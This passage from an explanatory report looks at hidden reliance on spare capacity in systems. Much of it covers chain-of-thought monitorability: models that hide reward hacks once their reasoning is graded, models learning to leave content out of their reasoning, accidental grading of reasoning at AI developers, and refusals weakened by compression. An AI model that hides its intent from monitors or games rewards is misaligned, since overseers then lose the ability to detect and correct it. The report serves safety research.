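| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, someone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would report an improvement of about 10%, although hacking overall had increased by a quarter and silent hacking had roughly quadrupled.

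Developers have ordinary reasons to grade a model's reasoning. Unrestricted chains of thought can contain material that breaks a company's content rules, so a team that wants to show them to users has reason to clean them up. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarize or clean up the text, which leaves the original unchanged. It also found that light pressure on the reasoning can make a model more capable and better behaved. It still advised developers to avoid strong pressure and be extremely cautious with light pressure, because they can't easily tell when the model begins to hide its intent.

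Training can also change a model's reasoning when it grades only the final answer, because the same model writes both. A reward for confident, polished answers might make the reasoning confident and polished too, with fewer of the doubts and false starts that show a reader what the model considered. Researchers call this *spillover*. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists it among the known threats to monitorability and adds another, a reward that poorly reflects what the developer wants.

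### Shorter reasoning and reasoning outside the text

Every token takes computing time and makes the user wait, so developers have reason to shorten chains of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) studies three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of this kind of shortening.

Their remedy is an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. They measure this as *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output:

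*I*(chain; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | chain)

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model gives a safe answer half the time and an unsafe answer half the time, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If a full chain of thought lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, it removes 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47. If a compressed chain allows only 60% confidence, it removes just 0.03 bits.

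The extra training improved monitorability in all three models, so the loss is at least partly reversible. The method doesn't need a monitor, so it avoids teaching a model to satisfy one. However, a chain of thought could predict an answer well and still leave out the reason for it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) finds that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. A developer can sometimes make supervision easier by using a smaller model that thinks for longer instead of a larger one that thinks briefly, but this takes more computing power. A team trying to minimize cost per answer would choose the larger model with the shorter reasoning.

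Developers can also let a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. A *looped* model passes information through the same layers several times for each token. With ten layers, four loops give 40 steps of computation per token and eight give 80. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measured monitorability at different numbers of loops on eight kinds of task. The written reasoning stayed about the same length on most of them. Between four and eight loops, changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability, so an engineer could not use length to check whether the text was still informative.

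Even the most basic measure of progress in pre-training is connected to readability. During pre-training a model learns to predict the next token, and developers judge it by its *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at the *i*th of *N* positions. If it gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the model improves and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity falls to about 2.5.

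OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity after pre-training can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

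This case fits the pattern better than accidental grading does. A pre-training team that lowers perplexity is doing its job. Its target doesn't include supervision, and no reasonable specification would require a model to stay bad at mental arithmetic. Yet anyone who supervises a model by reading its chain of thought relies on the model having to write things down. OpenAI's new measurements provide the missing joint test, which can reveal the loss but not prevent it.

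### How readable current models are

OpenAI tracks two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, which bears on whether it needs one. The second is *controllability*, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should contain. A highly controllable model could in principle leave out whatever a supervisor would most want to see.

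凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results of AISI's mathematics test, which rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached at most about 6 minutes.

That is almost a sevenfold increase, but it doesn't mean a model can do any 40-minute task without writing out its reasoning. Competition problems are short and self-contained, whereas an agent working on a large program has to keep track of files, results and plans. Reasoning text will remain informative about tasks well beyond what a model can do without it, but the number of such tasks is shrinking.

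To test controllability, AISI explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models omit things in ordinary use.

In March 2026 OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and called this good news. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. By November OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Both findings may hold if the effect of training depends on what it rewards. Even so, a developer can't assume that further training will keep control low.

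A model's ability to control its reasoning can also go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

Both quantities measure monitorability only indirectly, since a model that could hide something may still write it down. More direct tests also suggest that monitorability is declining. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports that in the company's standard evaluations, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' did. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

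AISI had warned in May 2026 that this was likely to happen unless developers acted. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that seeing what models are doing is more important because developers can't yet guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

### Anthropic's accidental grading

Chains of thought may have lost some readability by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed them to the reward function in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task) used to train Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. It occurred in office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

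*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, lists two earlier incidents. A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training. The older Opus 4 also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood thinks the Opus 4.6 error should have led Anthropic to change its process before the larger error affected Mythos.

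Redwood suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic build training tasks in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for making sure that none did. If so, the cause resembles the one in the 160 ms service, where nobody was responsible for adding up the two teams' times.

In other respects the incident is closer to the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning. No team gained anything by exposing the reasoning, and no target rewarded doing so. Training may still have optimized the reasoning, because a reward function that has access to it may score it even if nobody intended that.

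It is unclear how much harm these accidents did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put considerably less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. But he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects that Claude models don't sharply separate thinking from answering, so training on the answers also shapes the thinking. If he is right, most of the loss comes from this spillover, which would continue even if Anthropic fixed every bug.

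Redwood also observes that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models relied little on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not one of the company's top priorities. Outside researchers who wanted to study what these models intend needed readable reasoning more. Later models' reasoning may also become less readable if Anthropic starts their training with reasoning from the affected models.

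### OpenAI's accidental grading

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in several released models. During part of their reinforcement learning, the *graders*, language models that score another model's work, could read the chain of thought of the model they were scoring. OpenAI discovered this when it ran an automatic detector it had built on past training.

OpenAI had an explicit policy against such grading. In March 2025 it had publicly advised other developers against putting strong pressure on models' reasoning, and Redwood Research had praised it for apparently keeping its own models free of such pressure. Everyone who needed to know about the dependency could therefore have known. But until OpenAI built the detector, nothing reliably checked which text reached each grader.

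OpenAI concluded that the grading probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence for this:

- Graders that could read the reasoning gave scores much like those of graders that could not.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score.
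- In separate experiments, deliberate grading of reasoning did not change several properties of it. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

These tests could still miss effects that are too small or too rare. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader penalized only those attempts. The penalty would then affect 15 in every million training attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, but the average score would hardly change. The monitorability score might not change either, because the rest of the reasoning would be as clear as before.

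The comparison of graders also cannot rule out a small influence. Redwood estimates that the comparison could miss a difference in 1% of cases. Redwood guesses that the training involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of 1.5% of it is 1.5 billion tokens. Most published experiments on how quickly training damages monitorability may have used fewer tokens than that.

The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the grading made the models suppress something like a dangerous goal. Even if it did, he expects their reasoning would usually still reveal a harmful action as they carried it out. The main loss would be evidence of a model's bad aims before it acted on them.

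His assessment also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company added answers to his most important questions, but it did not publish the scale of its training, which is commercially sensitive, and some of its assurances are based on evidence it has not shared. He finds the evidence reasonable if OpenAI is assumed to be acting in good faith, but unconvincing if it is assumed to have reported selectively.

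Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on accidents of this kind. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, which could pass on unclear reasoning. Rewards for a model's answers also affect its reasoning. Either effect could plausibly matter more than a grader that scored 1.5% of the attempts.

### Limited capability

Safety can also depend on what a model is unable to do. A model that can't plan a long attack, or can't carry one out without obvious mistakes, is safer to use even if its aims are bad. The gap between a model's abilities and those it would need to cause a catastrophe is a safety margin.

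Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on this margin. Its argument that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

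The margin is hard to measure for an advanced AI model because evaluators are unsure of both the load and the point of collapse, which an engineer knows for the bakery's shelf. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR relied partly on other evidence to conclude that the model was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

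The margin also does not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared much more private data, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

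This is arguably a poor example of hidden slack, because Anthropic states the claim it relies on at the start of its argument. Making models more capable is also the purpose of the business, whereas no one set out to produce spare writing time. A developer can preserve the margin only by making the model less capable than it could be.

The objection is right about Anthropic's report, but many other arrangements rely on limited capability without documenting it. For example, a code review may work only because the model's mistakes are clumsy and easy to see. A firm that buys a more capable model may leave the review unchanged and never learn that it was designed for a weaker one.

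Limited capability and readable reasoning are also weaker safeguards together than they appear, because better pre-training undermines both. It raises a model's general ability and lets it do more reasoning without writing it down. The same improvement that makes a model capable of serious harm may therefore make its chain of thought less likely to reveal the danger.

### Refusals in compressed models

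Before release, developers train a model to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon. They or their customers may later *compress* the model to make it cheaper to run. *Quantization* stores each of the model's internal numbers with fewer bits, and *pruning* removes some of the numbers. Engineers usually compress a model to save memory and time without losing accuracy on ordinary tasks. If they test only for those goals, they don't check whether the model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse.

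Compression could make a model's refusals less reliable while its accuracy stays about the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses when its internal score for refusing exceeds its score for answering, and compression shifts the gap between the two scores at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Original lead of refusing over answering | Refusals lost after compression |
|---|---|
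| 2.0 | about 0.003% |
| 1.0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 16% |

The original model refuses all three kinds of request, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish a lead of 2.0 from one of 0.5. The larger lead leaves more safety slack if somebody later compresses the model.

The evidence suggests that moderate compression is often harmless. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, tested compressed models on qualities such as toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models with 4 bits per number were as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization even improved some of the qualities. Reducing models to 3 bits per number or pruning half of their numbers made them much less trustworthy. The models tested were older and weaker than today's, and refusal was only part of what the tests covered.

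Refusals are also easier to protect than readable reasoning, because their importance is widely known and an engineer can test the model on the same harmful requests before and after compression. If refusals disappear, it is probably because nobody repeated that test. The risk is greatest when one firm trains the model to refuse and another compresses it, assuming that the training will survive.

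### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. Governments and firms serve people partly because they can't function without them. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a firm needs workers and customers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where no law does, because they can strike, leave, refuse an order or stop buying.

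Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove the need for human participation one decision at a time. A firm that replaces workers cuts its costs, and a ministry that automates its offices answers letters faster. Once a machine can do a job, the job no longer requires human participation, which becomes slack in this report's sense. Each organisation can gain by removing it, but people as a whole lose some of their influence every time. Because the economy, the state and culture affect each other, a loss of influence in one could make the others harder to correct. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or any official intending harm.

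The argument fits the four conditions well. People's influence depends on institutions needing them, nothing guarantees that this need will continue, and a manager who automates an office has no reason to consider this dependence. It is also hard to imagine a test that would reveal the loss in advance, since institutions may keep treating people well for years after they no longer need them.

Institutions often protect people whose work they don't need, which is the strongest evidence against the view that people need economic leverage to be protected. Democracies support people who are too ill to work and pay pensions to the retired, who are often politically powerful because they vote. Laws, elections and moral beliefs may therefore be enough on their own. But these protections developed in societies that still needed most people's work, so it's unclear how well they would work in a society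 that needed very few workers.

Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing much of the population. Some of them give their citizens little say, but Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has remained a stable democracy. This suggests that it matters whether people secure their influence by other means before their participation becomes unnecessary.

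## Finding reliance that nobody has declared

In most of the cases so far, people learned what they had been relying on from an accident, an outage or repeated complaints. Engineers can sometimes find out sooner by removing a property to see what breaks, changing it slightly, inspecting a random sample, testing components together, or working out on paper how the system could fail. Each approach misses some kinds of reliance, so a team that uses only one can find no problems in an unsafe system.

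### Taking a service down on purpose

Chubby is a Google lock service, which programs on many computers use to agree on things such as which of them is in charge. Its worldwide version ran so reliably that other teams at Google began to build services that could not work without it. When Chubby did fail, those services failed too, and users noticed many of the outages. The teams would have prepared for weekly failures, but Chubby failed so rarely that they forgot it could.

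Google's engineers responded by making Chubby less reliable. Its availability target allows some downtime each quarter, and if real failures have not used it up, the engineers shut Chubby down themselves. If the target is 99.99%, a 90-day quarter, which has 129,600 minutes, allows about 13 minutes of downtime. Engineers call this the *error budget*. If real failures have taken 4 minutes, a planned outage can last up to about 9. Google's *Embracing Risk* says the company usually sets such targets by the quarter and tracks them weekly or even daily, so the engineers know how much downtime is left.

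Outages of this size don't take away anything Google promised. If a planned outage breaks a team's service, the team was relying on more than the target. It finds out soon after adding the dependency, while the engineers know the cause and can end the outage.

Short outages can still miss many dependencies. If a job needs Chubby for ten minutes every night, a nine-minute outage at a random time of day has a 1.3% chance of overlapping the job. At one outage a quarter, the first overlap would take about 19 years on average. An outage also doesn't reveal which teams rely on a service being fast. To find those teams, engineers can slow some requests down, or prevent the service from running faster when it is lightly loaded.

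Withdrawing slack to find out who relies on it is unsafe when the slack prevents serious harm, because people then discover the reliance through the harm. A bakery shouldn't stop washing the mixing bowl to see who falls ill. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that some of Google's products now have "error budgets of zero" for losses such as privacy breaches, which leaves no allowance for a planned failure. Google also exempts anti-lock brakes and pacemakers from its general rule against pursuing the last fraction of a percent of availability.

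If engineers instead run the experiment on a copy of the system with artificial requests, they will miss the dependent components the experiment is meant to find, because the copy includes only those that somebody knew about and connected.

### Changing only the chain of thought

A gentler method is to change one property, keep everything else the same, and see whether anything else changes. Redwood Research suggests this to find out whether a reward function has access to a model's reasoning. An engineer takes a finished training episode, alters only the chain of thought, and scores the episode again. If the reward function is a deterministic program, any change in the score proves that it has access to the reasoning. The test is harmless because the engineer can discard the new score.

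When the grader is a language model, its scores vary even if nothing has changed, so the engineer has to score each version many times. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 scores for each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (its typical random variation) of about 0.14 points. A real effect of half a point would be easy to detect at that level of noise, but detecting an effect of 0.05 points equally well would take 10,000 scores for each version.

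The choice of replacement text matters too. A grader might ignore most reasoning but mark an episode down if the model mentions a plan to cheat. Swapping one harmless passage for another would leave the score unchanged, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the grader has no access to the reasoning. Inserting something that a supervisor would badly want to know about would be a better test, but the engineer has to guess what the grader reacts to.

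The test also can't detect spillover from rewards for a model's answers. In that case the reward function doesn't take the reasoning as input, so the score won't change when the engineer alters the reasoning text.

### Inspecting a random sample

Redwood also suggests having a person read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If a share *p* of all episodes has a fault, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

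| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The first row corresponds to the larger of Anthropic's accidental-grading errors, and the last row roughly to the smaller one. Redwood thinks a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the larger error, and a couple of weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable check for future training. Such a fault is harder to find before the first training run, when there may be no representative sample of episodes to inspect.

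These figures assume that the inspector draws from all episodes. According to Anthropic, the larger error affected only three kinds of task, so an inspector who sampled only others would never have found it. Clustering can also make a fault easier to find. If a fault affects every episode of one rare task out of 500, an inspector who reads one episode of each task will find it within 500 readings instead of about 30,000. Redwood suggests concentrating some of the checks on parts of training with an unusually large influence, such as the end.

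The inspector also has to recognize the fault. Redwood's estimate assumes that somebody has told the inspector that the reasoning should not be there. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on realistic examples of reward hacking, the monitor detected about 90% of them. If an inspector overlooked one faulty episode in ten at random, 100 samples would still reveal the 8% fault more than 99.9% of the time. But Anthropic's monitor had particular blind spots, such as not reliably noticing when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded. Inspecting more samples doesn't help if the inspector never recognizes the fault.

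### Testing changes together

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. Ten changes require 10 tests to try each one alone, 45 to try each pair, and 1,024 to try every combination, including no changes. Thirty changes have 435 pairs and over a billion combinations.

A team can cover all the pairs with far fewer tests by trying several changes at once. For ten changes, six tests are enough. The first test has every change off. Each change is on in three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each change. There are ten such sets, and any two of them overlap, so every pair of changes is on together in at least one test. Each change in the pair is also on without the other in at least one test. If a test fails, the team still has to find out which of the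 six active changes caused the failure.

Even testing every pair of changes can miss a problem. In the invented example of the GPT-4o rewards, three changes each moved 15% of the weight away from the main reward signal. With any two of them, the candid answer still leads the flattering one by 0.5 points (0.70 × 2 − 0.30 × 3), so every test of one or two changes passes. The flattering answer moves ahead only when all three are combined, which a single test of the complete set would catch. That test is the most important one because it covers what users will receive.

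After the complete set of changes has failed, engineers often remove one change at a time to find the cause, as Anthropic did with the instructions for Claude Code. This works if removing one change is enough to fix the problem. If the GPT-4o example had a fourth change of the same size, the flattering answer would lead by 1 point with all four changes and by 0.25 with any one removed, so the test would not identify any of them as a cause.

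The same procedure can make safety slack look useless. Suppose two filters catch the same harmful messages. Removing either filter alone makes no difference, so each one looks unnecessary, and a team that acts on both results will remove all the protection.

Joint tests also cover only the components that someone thought to include. Leveson describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Riding on a ferry triggered the device, so the rental cars would not start when the ferries reached port, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The ferries had relied on every car being able to drive off, but the rental company had little reason to test its device on a ferry.

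All these tests could reveal the problem in the 160 ms service, but each needs something that the teams might not have:

| Method | What the engineers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Slow the old writing model down by 55 ms for a few minutes | A count of unchecked answers |
| Perturbation | Replay one request and change only the writing time | A request with a slow check |
| Sampling | Inspect answers that users have received | The new model already in use |
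| Joint testing | Run the new model with the checker | A test set that includes slow checks |

If one check in 200 is slow, a joint test with 100 random answers has a 39% chance of including a slow one. Withdrawal on the live service would also send unchecked answers to real users. Knowing what to look for before running any test would help.

### Working backwards from the harm

STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with the harm and works back to its possible causes. Google calls it a "paper and pencil method". It has four steps, which for the 160 ms service might go as follows:

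1. *Define the losses and hazards.* A loss is anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Here the loss is harm to a user from dangerous content, and the hazard is that the service sends an answer before the check has finished.
2. *Draw the control structure.* This is a diagram of which parts give commands and what information they get back. A release program sends each answer, and it receives the checker's verdict and the time. A manager approves new writing models, and receives the writing team's test results.
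3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command, the analyst asks what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Sending an answer is unsafe if it happens before the check has finished. Approving a model is unsafe if the model leaves too little time for a check.
4. *Explain how each unsafe action could happen.* The release program could send an unchecked answer because it has reached the 160 ms limit. The manager could approve a model that takes 95 ms because the test results contain nothing about how long checks take.

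In the fourth step, the analyst finds that the manager lacks a number. The analyst asks the checking team for its longest time, which is 90 ms, and subtracts that from 160 ms to get the real limit on writing, 70 ms. This identifies the undeclared reliance without running either component.

Leveson's handbook requires considering the worst case, even when a safeguard should prevent the harm. This rule is especially useful for finding slack. With the old model, a slow check did no harm because writing finished early, so a team that counted on the spare time would have removed late checks from its list of dangers.

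The analysis is only as accurate as people's answers. If the checking team knows that its checks take 50 ms on average but has never looked at the slowest ones, the manager will conclude that writing can safely take 110 ms.

Google has used STPA on some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with a program that reduces the computing quotas of internal services that consistently use less than they are allotted. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service's usage that was far too low, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the reduction so that somebody could object, but it sent no notice of the pending change. When the reduction took effect, it caused a major outage.

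The service was using the capacity that the faulty measurement showed as spare. The wait was slack, but it was useless because nobody knew about it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss observe that engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated quotas and much less to the information it received. An STPA analysis covers both. Falzone and Treynor Sloss were writing three years after the outage, so the example doesn't prove that an analyst would have predicted it.

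They report finding hundreds of possible failures, with each analysis taking some weeks of engineers' work. According to Leveson's handbook, STPA found every cause that older methods found in comparisons, and many more. This is encouraging, but both accounts come from people who promote the method, and identifying a possible failure doesn't show that an accident was prevented.

### Load-bearing assumptions

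STPA requires a system whose commands and information somebody can draw. For a broader plan, such as how a firm will supervise AI agents over the next two years, it may be easier to start with the plan's assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for this that RAND, a research organisation, developed for the US Army.

Planners list the assumptions in a finished plan. For each assumption, they ask whether the plan would have to change significantly if it were false, and whether a plausible event could make it false within the planning period. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls an assumption *load-bearing* if the plan's success depends heavily on it. For assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable to such events, planners choose *signposts*, or warning signs that the assumption is failing. They also decide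 how to protect the assumption and how to prepare in case it fails anyway.

Dewar and colleagues find unstated assumptions by looking at each choice in a plan and asking what would have to be true for it to be right. They can infer something about the war planners expect from a choice to favour attack over defence, but little from a promise to train excellent soldiers, because no army would choose to train bad ones. They identified 23 assumptions in one Army plan, 8 of them unstated. Among the examples they published, they judged only the unstated ones to be arguably important, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective.

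A firm could treat its code reviews in the same way. Having people read every AI-written change makes sense only if they can spot the mistakes, and the next model could make that assumption false. A good signpost would be a fall in the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

The method also covers assumptions that people once discussed openly, like the one about horizontal velocity in Ariane 5's software. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) says that unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

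Planners can never know that their list of load-bearing assumptions is complete. Dewar recommends showing it to outsiders as everything the planners could think of, since a newcomer may notice an obvious omission. Even a correct warning may come too late. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market fell before the company had fully considered the alternative.

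### Finding where a system gets stuck

Some reliance depends on a number that nobody can estimate by thinking about it, such as the load above which a computer service will not recover from an overload. Testing alone is unlikely to find this hidden capacity, because there are too many combinations of settings and loads to try. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, therefore search with cheap, rough tools first and use more expensive ones to check the results:

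| Tool | What it represents | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | The average behaviour of queues and retries | Seconds |
| Simulation | Individual requests, queues and retries | Minutes |
| Emulation | Real servers and network software doing pretend work | Hours |
| Stress test | The real service | Hours or more |

In their simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A program that gets no answer within 5 seconds tries again, up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. The server recovers within the remaining half hour if its queue can hold only 35 requests, but not if it can hold 150.

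The difference probably comes from how long a full queue takes to clear. A queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so programs give up and resend their requests long before an answer arrives, while a queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds. An engineer who saw a long queue as a useful buffer would choose the more dangerous setting.

According to the mathematical model, this server is likely to get stuck once about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 are waiting to try again. Engineers can run thousands of such calculations, check the interesting ones with a few dozen simulations, and then stress-test the real service at the settings most likely to make it fail. Isaacs and colleagues consider the earlier results of little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them.

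The tools that need fewer resources leave out some details. The mathematical model replaces individual time limits with averages, and becomes less accurate as retries multiply the work. The share of requests that were retries was 20% higher in the emulation than in the simulation, and the researchers were still investigating why. So far they have simulated at most three connected services. If a program that retries requests is left out of the model, the model can't predict what that program will do.

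### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a manager wants to know whether a buffer is necessary, and there has been no accident in ten years. She would expect that record whether the buffer protects nobody or has prevented several accidents, so it doesn't help her tell which is true. The Therac-20's interlocks produced this kind of record.

Removing the buffer would give her some evidence, but slowly. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the buffer is necessary, and that if it is, removing it will lead to an accident in 10% of years. After five years with no buffer and no accident, she should still think there is a 37% chance that it was necessary. It would take 21 such years to bring this down to 10%.

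A test that finds no problems is ambiguous in the same way. A planned Chubby outage may break nothing because no team depends on Chubby, or because the teams that do weren't using it at the time. It is also hard to tell whether searching for hidden reliance has prevented any failures. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and Dewar adds that prevented surprises are hard to count.

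A record of how often people use the slack is more informative than a record of accidents. The checking team could log every check that takes longer than 60 ms, and a hospital could log every time an interlock stops the beam. Such a log would quickly identify a buffer that the system uses every week, but it is much less useful for finding protection against rare events. If a system needs a buffer in one year out of fifty on average, the log has an 82% chance of being empty after ten years.

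## Keeping the slack that other parts need

Suppose an analyst has found that writing must finish within 70 ms for slow checks to finish in time. The 160 ms service is then safe only while people remember that limit, and they can easily forget it, as happened with the assumption behind Ariane 5's software. The next person who wants better answers will again see the 30 ms between 70 and 100 as unused time.

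### Contracts

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component needs from the others and what it promises as long as it gets that. Components fit together if everything that one of them assumes is something another guarantees. This contract would have saved the service:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The request is within the length limit | The answer is ready within 70 ms |
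| Checking | The answer arrives within 70 ms of the request | The verdict is ready within another 90 ms |
| Release | The verdict arrives within 160 ms of the request | Every answer that users receive has passed the check |

The new writing model takes 95 ms, so it fails a test of its own guarantee before anyone connects it to the checker.

The writing team can also see from the contract how much time it may use. The old model took 40 ms, so the team can spend another 30 ms on better answers without asking anyone. The old model would also have met a 40 ms guarantee, but that guarantee would have kept the team from using slack that no other part needed.

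A new version of a component can safely replace the old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A writing model that takes 60 ms meets this condition, but a checker that takes 100 ms doesn't. The two teams could still agree to change both contracts and move 10 ms from writing to checking.

Google's advertising systems work under requirements of this kind. Google decided at the outset that AdWords, which puts ads next to search results, must not slow down the search, and every later version has had to follow that rule. AdSense puts ads on other people's websites and only has to avoid delaying those pages, so its ads can take hundreds of milliseconds longer. Knowing this, Google could serve them from fewer locations and save a lot of money.

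Teams can exchange ranges before anyone knows the final numbers. *Design Margins as a Key to Understanding Design Iteration* describes an aerospace project that began without a settled operating temperature. It argues that teams, customers and suppliers should tell each other which values are available to them.

A contract between components can fail if nobody tests whether they meet it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds instead of the newton-seconds that the interface specification required. The figures were wrong by a factor of about 4.45, and no test compared the software's output with the specification.

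Machine learning is harder, because often nobody can write the guarantee. Engineers can at least record the conditions under which they measured a component. For example, they could record a checker's error rate as valid only for answers from one named writing model, and add a test that fails if someone replaces that model without measuring the rate again. This would have helped with the checker that caught far fewer of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's.

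### Budgets with an owner

A spacecraft can't weigh more than its rocket can lift, and its parts usually turn out heavier than engineers first estimate. Project managers therefore hold back some of the allowed mass and release it as the design matures. A hypothetical project that can launch 1,000 kg might keep 250 kg unallocated at the concept stage, 150 kg after the preliminary design, 80 kg after the detailed design and almost nothing at launch. A team whose instrument has grown heavier has to ask the manager for more mass.

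A shared reserve can also be smaller than separate reserves combined. Suppose a spacecraft has ten components, and the error in each mass estimate has a standard deviation of 5 kg. If every team keeps a reserve of two standard deviations, the reserves total 100 kg. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of √10 × 5, or about 16 kg, so a shared reserve of two standard deviations is about 32 kg. The saving disappears if all ten estimates are wrong for the same reason, such as a shared assumption about cable weight.

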